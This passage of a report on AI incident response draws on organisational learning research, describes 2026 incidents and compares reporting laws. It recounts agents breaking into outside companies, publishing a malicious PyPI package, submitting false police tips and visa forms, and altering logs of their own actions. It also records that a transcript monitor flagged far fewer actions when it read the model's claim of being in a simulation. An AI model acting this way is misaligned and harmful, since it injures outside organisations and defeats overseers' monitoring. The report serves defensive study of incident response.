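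How much an adviser can help also depends on what the caller has available. *Rapid Dantrolene Administration with Body Temperature Monitoring Is Associated with Decreased Mortality* links quick treatment to survival in Japan, but Cieniewicz and Trzebicki found that only 20% of the Polish departments stocked dantrolene and only 16% of hospitals could give it within five minutes of suspecting a reaction. Similarly, an expert who tells an AI company to stop every running copy of a model can help only if the company has a list of the copies and a way to stop them.

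### Drawing lessons from one or two cases

Surgeons can learn from hundreds of cases, but an organisation may have experienced a rare event only once or never. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), the organisation theorists March, Sproull and Tamuz proposed ways to learn from such events. They suggested recording each event in more detail, collecting interpretations from people who saw it differently, and treating near-misses and imagined events as additional cases. In their view, a near-miss can teach almost as much as a disaster because it shows what could easily have happened.

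People may confidently draw a false lesson from a few incidents. If half of all incidents of some kind would end well whatever the responders did, a useless countermeasure would appear to work twice in a row 25% of the time. If two other firms had also tried it once each, the chance that it would appear to work all four times would be about 6%. Pooling firms' experience can therefore correct false lessons, provided that firms report failures as readily as successes.

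Organizations can overlook a warning when the outcome is good, as NASA did with the space shuttle Atlantis. A piece of foam insulation broke off and damaged one of the shuttle's booster rockets, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little to follow up. In 2003 a similar loss of foam destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) attributes the difference in response to NASA's having classed the Atlantis flight as a success and the Columbia flight as a failure.

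Experience of harmless cases can make responders slower to act on a dangerous one. People who had seen a shuttle survive losing foam had some reason to think a later loss was a familiar, minor problem. OpenAI's on-call staff may have made the same mistake in June, when they saw no need to stop the test after the message-board alert.

### Airlines, railways and rockets

Researchers have also measured whether organisations that have had more failures in the past have fewer later. These studies test prevention rather than response, so they are only indirectly relevant to whether an experienced responder would contain an incident faster. They are relevant to whether organisations can learn from rare events, both their own and those of others.

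Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 310 US airlines that had 1,346 accidents and serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. Airlines with more past events had slightly lower event rates later, but the variety of causes mattered much more. An airline whose past events were one standard deviation more varied had about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about four. Once the researchers accounted for this variety, the number of past events made no clear difference.

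One airline executive gave an example of how variety helps. A pilot took off without de-icing the plane, and within a year a maintenance crew forgot to replace the covers on two engines. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline realised that its pressure for on-time departures had hurried both the pilot and the crew. Two icing accidents would probably have led only to a reminder about ice. A pool covering many kinds of AI incident could similarly reveal weaknesses that a single firm would miss, even if none of the earlier incidents closely matched the latest one.

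Airlines with simple fleets improved after varied accidents of their own, while the largest carriers improved as the whole industry gained experience. But Haunschild and Sullivan measured industry experience by the total distance all airlines had flown, which grows every year, so better aircraft or tighter regulation would have produced the same pattern. If the difference is real, small AI firms might be less able to use other firms' experience without help, even though they would gain most from pooling it.

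Railways provide more direct evidence. In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, Baum and Dahlin (2007) analyzed the accident costs of major US freight railways from 1975 to 2001. Railways learned mainly from their own experience when their accident rates were close to their targets. When their rates were far from target, in either direction, they learned less from their own experience and more from that of other railways. A company that has just had a serious incident may therefore be unusually willing to listen to outsiders.

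In *My Accident or Yours?*, Dahlin and Baum (2025) returned to the same industry and years and found that railways learned more from others' accidents than from their own, mainly through outside agencies' recommendations and through regulation. An agency's recommendations helped more than its analyses, which suggests that a pool should tell its members what to change as well as what happened.

Rocket launches provide cleaner outcomes, since a launch usually either succeeds or fails. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) compared how past successes and failures affected later launches. They covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail later, while success brought little improvement. Organisations learned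 poorly from small failures and near-misses, which March and his colleagues hoped they would use.

Individuals may differ from organisations. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, by KC, Staats and Gino, also examined 71 heart surgeons and some 6,500 procedures. The surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from colleagues' failures than from colleagues' successes. The paper explains this by suggesting that people blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's on bad decisions, so they look harder for lessons in other people's failures. That would be a reason to let outsiders study an incident, since the people involved may be too ready to call it bad luck.

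### A flaw in the usual method

Some of this apparent learning may be a statistical illusion. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* examines the usual method, which predicts each outcome from running totals of past successes and failures. It lists the airline study, the 2007 railway study and the launch study among those that used a version of this method.

The problem is easiest to see by cutting an organisation's record after every failure. Each piece, except perhaps the last, is a run of successes followed by one failure. The failure comes when the piece's count of successes is at its highest, so successes seem to bring on failure. The next piece begins with more successes, so the organisation seems to have learned from the failure. This happens even if every outcome is random. A second problem is that running totals keep every old result, which makes standard significance tests produce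 too many false positives.

To test the method, the researchers took records of 41,704 US liver transplants and assigned deaths to patients at random, 1,000 times. When they applied the method to these randomly assigned deaths, surgeons appeared to learn strongly from them. With the real deaths, the apparent learning was only about half as large.

The researchers then used data on 111,719 transplants to test whether a death within a day of surgery made the next patient at the same centre safer. If anything, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was higher, by 0.74 percentage points from a base of about 1%. Transplants were about nine days apart on average, which leaves little time for an inquiry to change anything, but the researchers also found no sign of learning when they looked back over the previous ten transplants.

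This does not prove that airlines, railways and launch organisations failed to learn, as the researchers point out. Haunschild and Sullivan's study is less exposed to the problem than most because it counted only events from the previous three years, and *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* recommends such a fixed window as the remedy. But the study also included each airline's age, which can cause similar trouble when combined with a running total of failures. Its finding about variety seems safer than the simple claim that more failures lead to fewer later.

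### How long experience lasts

The same studies give rough estimates of how fast organisations forget. Haunschild and Sullivan got the best fit when they gave full weight to events from the past year, two-thirds weight to events from the year before, and one-third weight to events from the year before that. Other weightings made little difference to their main results, so the best fit is weak evidence for a particular rate of forgetting.

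In the launch study, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures after a year but only 34% of what they had learned from successes, according to strategy+business. The pooling model used a figure of about 78%. At 89%, the chance that a pool of ten firms remembers at least one relevant case rises from 86% to about 99%. At 34%, it falls to 37%. These figures come from the kind of model that the liver transplant researchers criticised, but they suggest that a pool should write down its successful responses promptly. People may not feel the need to study an incident that ended well.

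An organisation can record its lessons in rules and documents, but only people have the skill of acting quickly, and they lose it without practice. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Arthur, Bennett and colleagues combined the results of 53 studies. After more than a year without practice, performance had dropped by 1.4 standard deviations, so the average person would do worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training. Performance dropped more on mental tasks than on physical ones. Many of the studies used artificial tasks, and an expert with years of general practice would probably lose less. Even so, someone who handled one AI incident two years ago may remember what happened but no longer be able to respond quickly.

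Drills can maintain such skills. A good example is training for shoulder dystocia, in which a baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth and staff have only minutes to free it. Draycott and colleagues (2008) compared births at a hospital in Bristol, England, before and after all its maternity staff began practising on a mannequin. The share of babies with shoulder dystocia who were injured fell from 9.3% to 2.3%. The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed, but it measured harm to patients rather than test scores.

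Written instructions help in a crisis too. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013), Arriaga and colleagues ran 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies, randomly choosing which ones each team would handle with checklists and which from memory. Teams missed 6% of the essential steps with the checklists and 23% without them. Because the patients were simulated, the trial could not measure how many lives checklists would save, and it tested only emergencies that already had a checklist.

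Drills have the same limitation, because their designers must know roughly what to rehearse. Haunschild and Sullivan note that airlines simulate many dangerous situations but that there are too many possible combinations to cover. It makes sense for AI companies to rehearse the steps that almost any serious incident would require, such as saving logs where agents cannot reach them, finding every running copy of a model, and reaching someone with the authority to stop it. Practising these steps would also show whether the company can carry them out.

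Once the immediate danger has passed, it can be better to slow down. Desai and Madsen (2022), in *Take Your Time?*, extended the launch data to 2017 and found that organisations generally learn more when they repeat a task quickly, but a slower pace is better after a failure or when the task is new or complex. Both exceptions applied to OpenAI in July 2026, when it restarted its cybersecurity tests after only two days.

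### Applying this to AI responders

None of these studies observed people responding to AI incidents. Chen and colleagues' finding that Microsoft's engineers resolved incidents faster with a troubleshooting guide comes closer. But those incidents were cloud service failures, not agents breaking out of their limits, and the engineers were helped by written guides rather than by responders who had seen similar incidents. The incidents with guides may also have been easier to resolve.

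Experience may help less with AI incidents than in medicine, because AI models change quickly while human anatomy is much the same from one patient to the next. An AI agent may also work around a countermeasure. The medical estimates are therefore a poor guide to how much time an experienced AI responder would save.

Companies could start to measure whether experience helps by recording, for each serious incident, when responders recognised it, contained it and found its cause, and whether any of them had handled a similar one before. They would also have to record severity, because they will tend to call in the most experienced people for the worst incidents. Without adjusting for severity, experience could appear to make the response worse. Drills could allow a fairer comparison, since a company can give several teams the same simulated incident and choose at random which teams can call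 an expert.

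## Recognising that a new incident resembles an earlier one

A company can find someone who has handled a similar incident only if it can tell which earlier incidents were similar. To do that, it needs records of those incidents, written in terms that other people can search. When a new incident begins, a responder compares it with those records and must be able to use the closest match to find someone who worked on that incident and is available to help.

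Two incidents can do the same harm to the victim or share a mechanism, meaning how and why the AI system came to do that harm. They can also involve the same system, such as a model or a supplier's test environment, or need the same remedy. The right person to respond often depends on which of these the incidents share, as Anthropic's incidents in 2026 show.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

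When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, Anthropic had records of similar incidents but did not know it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company found them. On July 23 it began searching transcripts, the full records of what its Claude models wrote and did, for security tests in which a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It stopped all such tests the same day, and by July 24 it had found three incidents. It began telling the victims on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. The two victims it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

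In each case Claude was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a target machine and retrieve hidden data. An outside company, Irregular, built the test environments. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic searched for incidents matching OpenAI's account and within a day found cases that had gone unnoticed for up to three months.

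This first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a fourth incident. The AI agents Anthropic relied on for the search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It included a break-in that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out in January.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It filtered these for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the filter selected. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

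The four known incidents are a test of the wider search, which found all of them. But a search that catches only three-quarters of incidents would still find all four 32% of the time, and the known incidents may be easier to find than the unknown ones. False alarms are also a problem. If the second pass had wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000, staff would have had 920 false alarms to read alongside the seven runs in which the four incidents took place.

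A search that finds nothing is informative only if people know what it covered. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained to Anthropic on September 2 that it had not fully explained which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs included. Similarly, if one company asked another whether it had seen a certain kind of incident and the answer was no, the first company would need to know what the other had searched.

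### When the model's own account misleads the search

An AI reviewer can also read the right transcript and misjudge it. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote throughout its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

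Anthropic later tested whether a monitor that reviews transcripts after the event would have caught this. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

Discarding the model's reasoning altogether would be a mistake. In another of the incidents, an internal research model realised that it had broken into a real company and stopped. The monitor would have caught that case, but probably only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning. A search for similar incidents should therefore process each transcript twice, with and without the model's explanation, and send it to a person if the results differ.

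The company's own investigators had a similar problem. On July 30 Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that their targets were part of a simulation. On September 9 it withdrew that judgement and reported two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, which led them to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task. Anyone seeking help based on the July diagnosis would have asked for a specialist in test infrastructure, but after the September diagnosis they would also have needed people who study how training shapes a model's behaviour.

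### Warnings recorded as something else

Some incidents are hard to match because nobody has recorded them as incidents. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted an invented tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, and police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after it was submitted, according to TechCrunch's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

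A search for break-ins was unlikely to find this case, because the model was supposed to be using the web and its instructions did not rule out submitting forms. In the police records, it was one more piece of spam. Somebody had to think of false form submissions as a kind of incident before anyone could search for them.

People at OpenAI saw the warning sign, the agents' message board, in late May. If they had logged it where the responders to the June 27 alert could search, the board's name alone should have connected the two sightings. Matching exact names is easier than judging whether two incidents are alike, and a company can start doing it without agreeing on a vocabulary with its competitors.

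In other cases the information exists but outsiders cannot see it. Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three companies' websites during a security test in May, and Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it, as Bot Mutiny notes. Nobody outside the company could have matched a July incident to that one. Records can also be missing inside a company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that, until April 2026, turned off both the filters and the logging of what they flagged. Staff looking for those exchanges later would have had to search the raw transcripts.

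### Which likeness a responder needs

The table compares four incidents from the summer of 2026, including one at the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute ran a single security challenge 122 times across several models and found that in ten runs agents had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. The last column lists the steps that each incident seems to have required first.

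| Incident | Harm | How the agent reached outsiders | System | Urgent remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Break-in at an outside company | Exploited an unknown software flaw | OpenAI research models | Stop every agent, replace stolen credentials |
| Malicious PyPI package | Code run on 15 outside systems, then a break-in | Internet left open by mistake | Mythos 5, Irregular's test environment | Withdraw the package, warn those who installed it, replace credentials |
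| UK AISI test | Unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations | Internet open on purpose | Mostly Mythos 5, UK AISI's test | Cut internet access, warn those targeted |
| False police tip | False information given to police | Ordinary web access | Haiku 4.5, automated web test | Tell the police to discard the tip |

Similar harm is the easiest resemblance to notice between incidents, but it can be a poor guide to their causes. The Hugging Face and PyPI incidents both ended with an agent using stolen credentials inside another company's systems. But OpenAI needed someone who could find the flaw its agents had escaped through, while Anthropic and Irregular needed someone to check their network settings.

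Responders can identify a useful contact from the system involved. Irregular had built the environments for all four of Anthropic's break-ins, so it was the obvious company to call even before anyone understood the models' behaviour. A shared model name is weaker evidence. In a simulated version of the capture-the-flag incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%. Anthropic warns that the exact rates depend on how it built the simulation.

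An incident's mechanism matters most for finding the cause and deciding when to restart, and establishing it often takes experiments. Anthropic replayed parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. When it added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 carried on at about the same rate when there was stronger evidence that it was not in a simulation, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The two models had been in similar test environments with the same kind of misconfiguration, but clearer instructions would probably have done more to restrain Opus 4.7 than Mythos 5.

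Experiments can also compare incidents at different companies. Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack and ran nine models through it. Eight never attacked. The ninth was a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored, and it attacked in 38% of runs. OpenAI found that some of its own models had earned rewards for similar behaviour in training. Together, these findings suggest a shared mechanism, although the simulation used much easier exploits than the real attack.

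Responders can't wait for such experiments during containment. They need someone who has stopped similar behaviour, whatever its cause, so incidents should be matched first by the remedy they need. But the same remedy can work differently on different models. Anthropic tested a filter that checks each action before the model carries it out. The filter would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. In a small number of trials, Opus 4.7 usually gave up its attack on the real target once blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different route. Someone who had stopped Opus 4.7 with this filter could easily overestimate how well it would work on the next model. Records of remedies should therefore include which model the remedy stopped and how the model reacted.

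### Databases, labels and severity scores

Public databases list earlier cases, but one category can cover incidents that call for different experience. A record in the AI Incident Database gives the date, the alleged developer, deployer and victims, the system involved and a machine-assigned risk category. One record, about a law firm's use of an Anthropic system in court cases, is categorised as "False or misleading information". The false police tip would fit the same category, but someone who had dealt with a flawed court filing would know little about stopping an agent that submits forms. The database also lists incidents by company, so a searcher can learn that a company was involved in something similar, but must still find the employee who dealt with it.

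Incident records also often leave out the response. *When AI Fails, What's Next* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examines 9,705 entries from three public databases, the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, with each entry represented by one news article. An AI model found no reported response in 2,803 of the articles (29%). News reports tend to cover lawsuits, fines and public statements, while the engineering fixes that a responder most needs usually stay inside the company.

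A news article can also repeat an early diagnosis after it has been revised. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covered the September assessment, but its opening gave the misconfiguration as the cause and described the model as having believed the information in its environment. A database entry based on that opening would miss the main change in Anthropic's view.

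Popchanovska and colleagues sorted the responses into 32 types, such as incident investigation, product restrictions and action by a court. This is the nearest thing to a public index of remedies, although it records what companies reportedly did, not whether the responses worked. To check the labels, two people independently gave each of the same 300 records up to five labels. They chose identical sets for only 81 records (27%).

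Partial agreement was much better. The two annotators scored 0.66 overall on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels that two people share by the number that either of them used. If one person chooses A, B and C and the other chooses B, C and D, they share two labels out of four and score 0.5. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76. The lowest kappa for an individual label was 0.17, for measures against conflicts of interest.

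A matching system that demanded identical labels would therefore often fail to connect two descriptions of the same event. It should rank records by how much their labels overlap. Companies would probably agree less than these annotators, who read the same text and followed the same instructions. (The sample also over-represented rare labels, so its figures may not hold for ordinary records.)

Having a single AI model label everything could make the labels more consistent. The model's labels agreed with each annotator's more closely than the annotators' agreed with each other, with overall Jaccard scores of 0.76 and 0.81. But the model first had to extract the responses from the articles, and a second AI model judged 86.7% of a sample of 375 extracted statements faithful to the source. Most of the errors left out a hedge or an attribution. A company's promised fix can then appear in the index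 as a completed one, and a responder may phone to ask about a countermeasure that nobody tried.

Labels matter less when there are few cases. For example, one coordinator could read accounts of all 44 incidents in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. METR selected them by what the agents did, so the list is closer to what a responder needs than one sorted by harm. But many of these incidents may never have needed an emergency response, so there may be nobody with experience of containing them.

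Severity scores help decide how fast to respond and how many people to involve, but two equally severe incidents may need different experts. People also disagree about severity. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) grouped the police tip with other cases that it said had "minimal real-world impact", but the Philadelphia police stressed how serious it was for an AI system to pose as a person with knowledge of a homicide. A matching system could use severity to order the queue but not to compare incidents.

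Another approach is to send warnings out before anyone asks. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard report for flaws in AI systems and a coordination centre that would pass each report to the developers and others affected. Tags for the model, the supplier and the type of flaw could determine who receives each report. If a tagged report of the misconfiguration had existed in January, every company using the same supplier's test environments could have checked its settings. Sending warnings does not itself find an experienced responder, but people who reply that they have seen the flaw before would be good candidates for the directory described below.

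### How clinicians match unexplained cases

Clinical geneticists have a similar problem. A doctor may suspect that a change in a gene explains a child's illness, but one patient is rarely enough to be sure. The Matchmaker Exchange connects databases around the world so that the doctor can find a colleague with a similar patient.

The doctor enters a short profile in one of the databases, giving the suspected gene, the patient's symptoms in a standard vocabulary, or both. That database sends the profile to the others. Each compares it with its own cases and returns the closest matches, with a contact for each. The full medical records stay where they are. The two doctors then talk and decide whether the cases match and how much more to share.

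Two matching cases may both still be unexplained. A company should therefore be able to enter an AI incident before it understands what happened, and it should be possible to match two open cases. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI each had an open, unexplained case until stolen credentials linked the two.

Credentials could also have allowed an automatic match. Each company could submit a hash of every stolen credential. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint that anyone can compute from the credential but nobody can practically reverse if the credential is long and random. If two hashes match, both companies hold the same credential, and neither has to reveal it. The method is less safe for hostnames, because an outsider can guess likely names and hash them too. In July, it would have worked only if OpenAI had looked through the agents' files earlier than it did.

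Geneticists have a big advantage because genes have standard names. Two doctors who suspect the same gene will enter the same name, but one AI company might call a behaviour a sandbox escape while another calls it an access violation. Model versions, suppliers and software packages do have exact names, so an AI directory could match incidents on those first, then on behaviours chosen from a short agreed list.

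### A directory for AI incidents

A directory built this way would hold a short entry for each incident, while the logs and transcripts would stay with the company. The table shows a rough entry for the PyPI incident, based on what Anthropic has published.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | Agent created an account on a public registry and published malicious code |
| Route to outsiders | Internet left open by misconfiguration; confirmed |
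| Cause | Biased reasoning about whether targets were real; root cause unknown, diagnosis revised in September |
| Systems | Mythos 5, Irregular's test environment, PyPI |
| Steps tried | Stopped all security tests and searched transcripts; in later tests, a monitor that read the model's reasoning missed the case |
| Contact | A duty number that reaches someone who worked on it |

The entry records the cause separately from the observed behaviour because the diagnosis may change. When it does, the directory should run the comparison again and notify anyone whose earlier match depended on the old diagnosis. The entry also lists steps that failed, so that a responder in a hurry can avoid repeating them. A company would have to replace the contact named in the entry when that person left, or the entry would lead to somebody who knew no more than the caller.

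A blank field should not count against a match. Hugging Face could describe the attacker's behaviour and the credentials it had taken, but not the model or the cause. If the directory treated those blanks as differences, the victim of an attack would get worse matches than the model's developer, even though the victim may need help sooner.

Rare features should count for more than common ones. One standard method gives a feature a weight of log₂(N/n), where N is the number of entries and n is the number that have the feature. If 30 entries in a directory of 60 involve a break-in at an outside company, sharing that feature adds one point to a match. If only three involve a supplier's test environment with an open internet connection, sharing that feature adds about 4.3 points. If those three also involved break-ins, a new incident with both features would rank closest to them.

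Even a fairly accurate comparison would return many wrong matches. Suppose one of the 60 entries is relevant, and the directory has an 80% chance of returning it and a 5% chance of returning each of the others. On average it would return 0.8 correct matches and about three wrong ones, so only about one in five of the suggested contacts would be right. That rate would be too low if each referral meant a week of contracts and security checks, but if each took a ten-minute phone call, a coordinator could try all the suggested contacts in under an hour.

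The coordinator would need questions that separate cases which look alike. If an agent has reached the internet, the coordinator could first ask whether it broke through a barrier or found an open connection, then whether it stops or tries another route when blocked. The coordinator should then record which suggested matches helped. After enough incidents, these records would show which features predict a helpful match, and the weights could be based on that evidence instead of on rarity alone.

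Anonymous entries would give companies little protection. So few developers run frontier models that the date and type of test may be enough to identify one. Victims may want secrecy too. Anthropic left the organisations' names out of its October report, partly at their request, and so gave less detail about each case. The directory could show a searcher only the contact and the features that matched, and let the person who handled the case decide what else to disclose.

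Companies could test this before building anything shared. Two employees would separately enter the same 20 past incidents, and a third would check how often searching with one person's entry finds the other's entry for the same incident. If the directory cannot match two descriptions of one incident from the same company, it is unlikely to match similar incidents from different companies.

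## How reports of AI incidents reach other organisations

A directory like this would hold only the incidents that companies reported to it. AI companies don't have one yet, only laws, agreements and government announcements, most less than two years old. None of these connected OpenAI and Hugging Face during the July 2026 incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the incident shows a need for better information-sharing requirements.

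### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, which supervises those models. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, developers that sign the code send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then an update every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

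The reports cover the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the model's role, the company's corrective steps and the root cause. Signatories also agree to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and third parties a clear way to report them. To use such a channel in July, Hugging Face would have needed to know whose model was attacking it.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the attack, but it may not have been required to. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that the attack did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property, so it arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. The AI Office still judged OpenAI's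 disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Other companies may respond by writing fuller reports, or by not reporting when the law leaves them a choice.

The AI Office can investigate a company, but the reporting rules do not provide for it to send responders. The rules also do not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons across the industry, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. Another developer with the same weakness might therefore learn nothing from a report, even if the report met every deadline.

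### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models (the largest and most capable ones) to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The term covers death or injury resulting from a stolen model or from loss of control over one. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which in outline means the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. Some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls count as well.

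GovAI reports that California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet this threshold. The attack injured nobody, and the damage from 41 compromised servers was far below $1 billion. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, because METR and Redwood found that agents had altered the logs of their own actions, but it covers only deception that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

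Under SB 53, developers report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Although the office coordinates the state's response to disasters, the law does not give it the job of sending responders to AI incidents. Its job is to review the reports and, from 2027, publish an anonymised yearly summary. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout, in which an agent escapes its limits, has so far clearly met the law's definition. If that continues, other developers will learn little about breakouts from the summaries.

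New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of an incident, so companies will have to report faster but not report many more kinds of incident. In New York, a new agency called DIGIT will monitor incidents and enforce the law.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object that the RAISE Act determines which models it covers by the money and computing power used to train them. They would also consider how much autonomy an agent has, what tools it can use and where it operates. They cite a June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto that AI models anyone can download could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself between devices. If someone released such a worm, its victims would know first, while the model's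 developer, who has the duty to report, would probably have no logs of what the worm did. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy a model.

### The Super Intelligence Force

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report an AI breakout, but the White House began demanding such reports in October 2026. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it. The department processed none of the applications.

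The next day the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". But Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) noted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the task force had not explained how it would enforce the demand or penalise companies that ignored it.

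Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. Its leaders instead appeal to an agreement that AI companies' chief executives signed in September. President Trump has called the agreement "morally binding", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A company that refused to report might lose favour with the government, but it is not clear that refusing would break any law.

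*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15. The task force has 120 days from that date, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building the system through which AI companies will report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) and other problems. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Michael had described progress on national reporting standards by November 12.

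The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA offers companies voluntary channels for reporting control incidents and near-misses to the three agencies. This voluntary process has clear definitions, while Michael is still designing the federal government's supposedly compulsory one.

A memo dated December 7 also supports voluntary reporting. It gives federal agencies 12 months, until December 2027, to encourage companies to share information about cyber threats and to propose ways of reducing the liability that reporting can bring (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*). Companies would still have to fix the flaws they reported. The task force's 120-day period ends about ten months before the agencies' deadline, so the reporting system could begin before the legal protection does.

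The table compares the four processes. The last column lists what the receiver does with a report, and no entry includes sending help.

| Process | What triggers a report | First report due | Receiver | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | Can investigate |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office of Emergency Services | Reviews reports, publishes a yearly summary from 2027 |
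| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | DIGIT | Monitors incidents, enforces the law |
| Super Intelligence Force | Any incident involving a company's models | Immediately | Task force | Process still in design |

All four rules require the developer to report, but in July only Hugging Face knew of the attack, and none of the rules required it to report. A deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't speed up discovery. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip, and a 72-hour rule would have shortened only the time between finding it and reporting it.

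### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The March 2025 agreement between the Frontier Model Forum's six member firms covers three categories of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page. The first is vulnerabilities, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. The second is threats, meaning attempts to steal or manipulate a model. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously. A company that saw its agents organising on an unauthorised message board could probably report it under the third category, although none of the categories mentions control incidents.

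Recipients may use what they learn only for nine safety and security purposes, including improving threat detection, testing models, strengthening safeguards and finding weaknesses in a company's own systems. These limits make sharing less risky for the sender, because a competitor may not use the information simply to make a better product.

The Frontier Model Forum calls its first-year results promising and reports "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" and help in developing resources against misuse. But its May 2026 brief includes no examples of the improvements and no count of the warnings that members exchanged. The Future of Life Institute found the details of how companies use the agreement unclear. The Forum has reason to withhold examples, since publishing one could expose a weakness that some members have not fixed.

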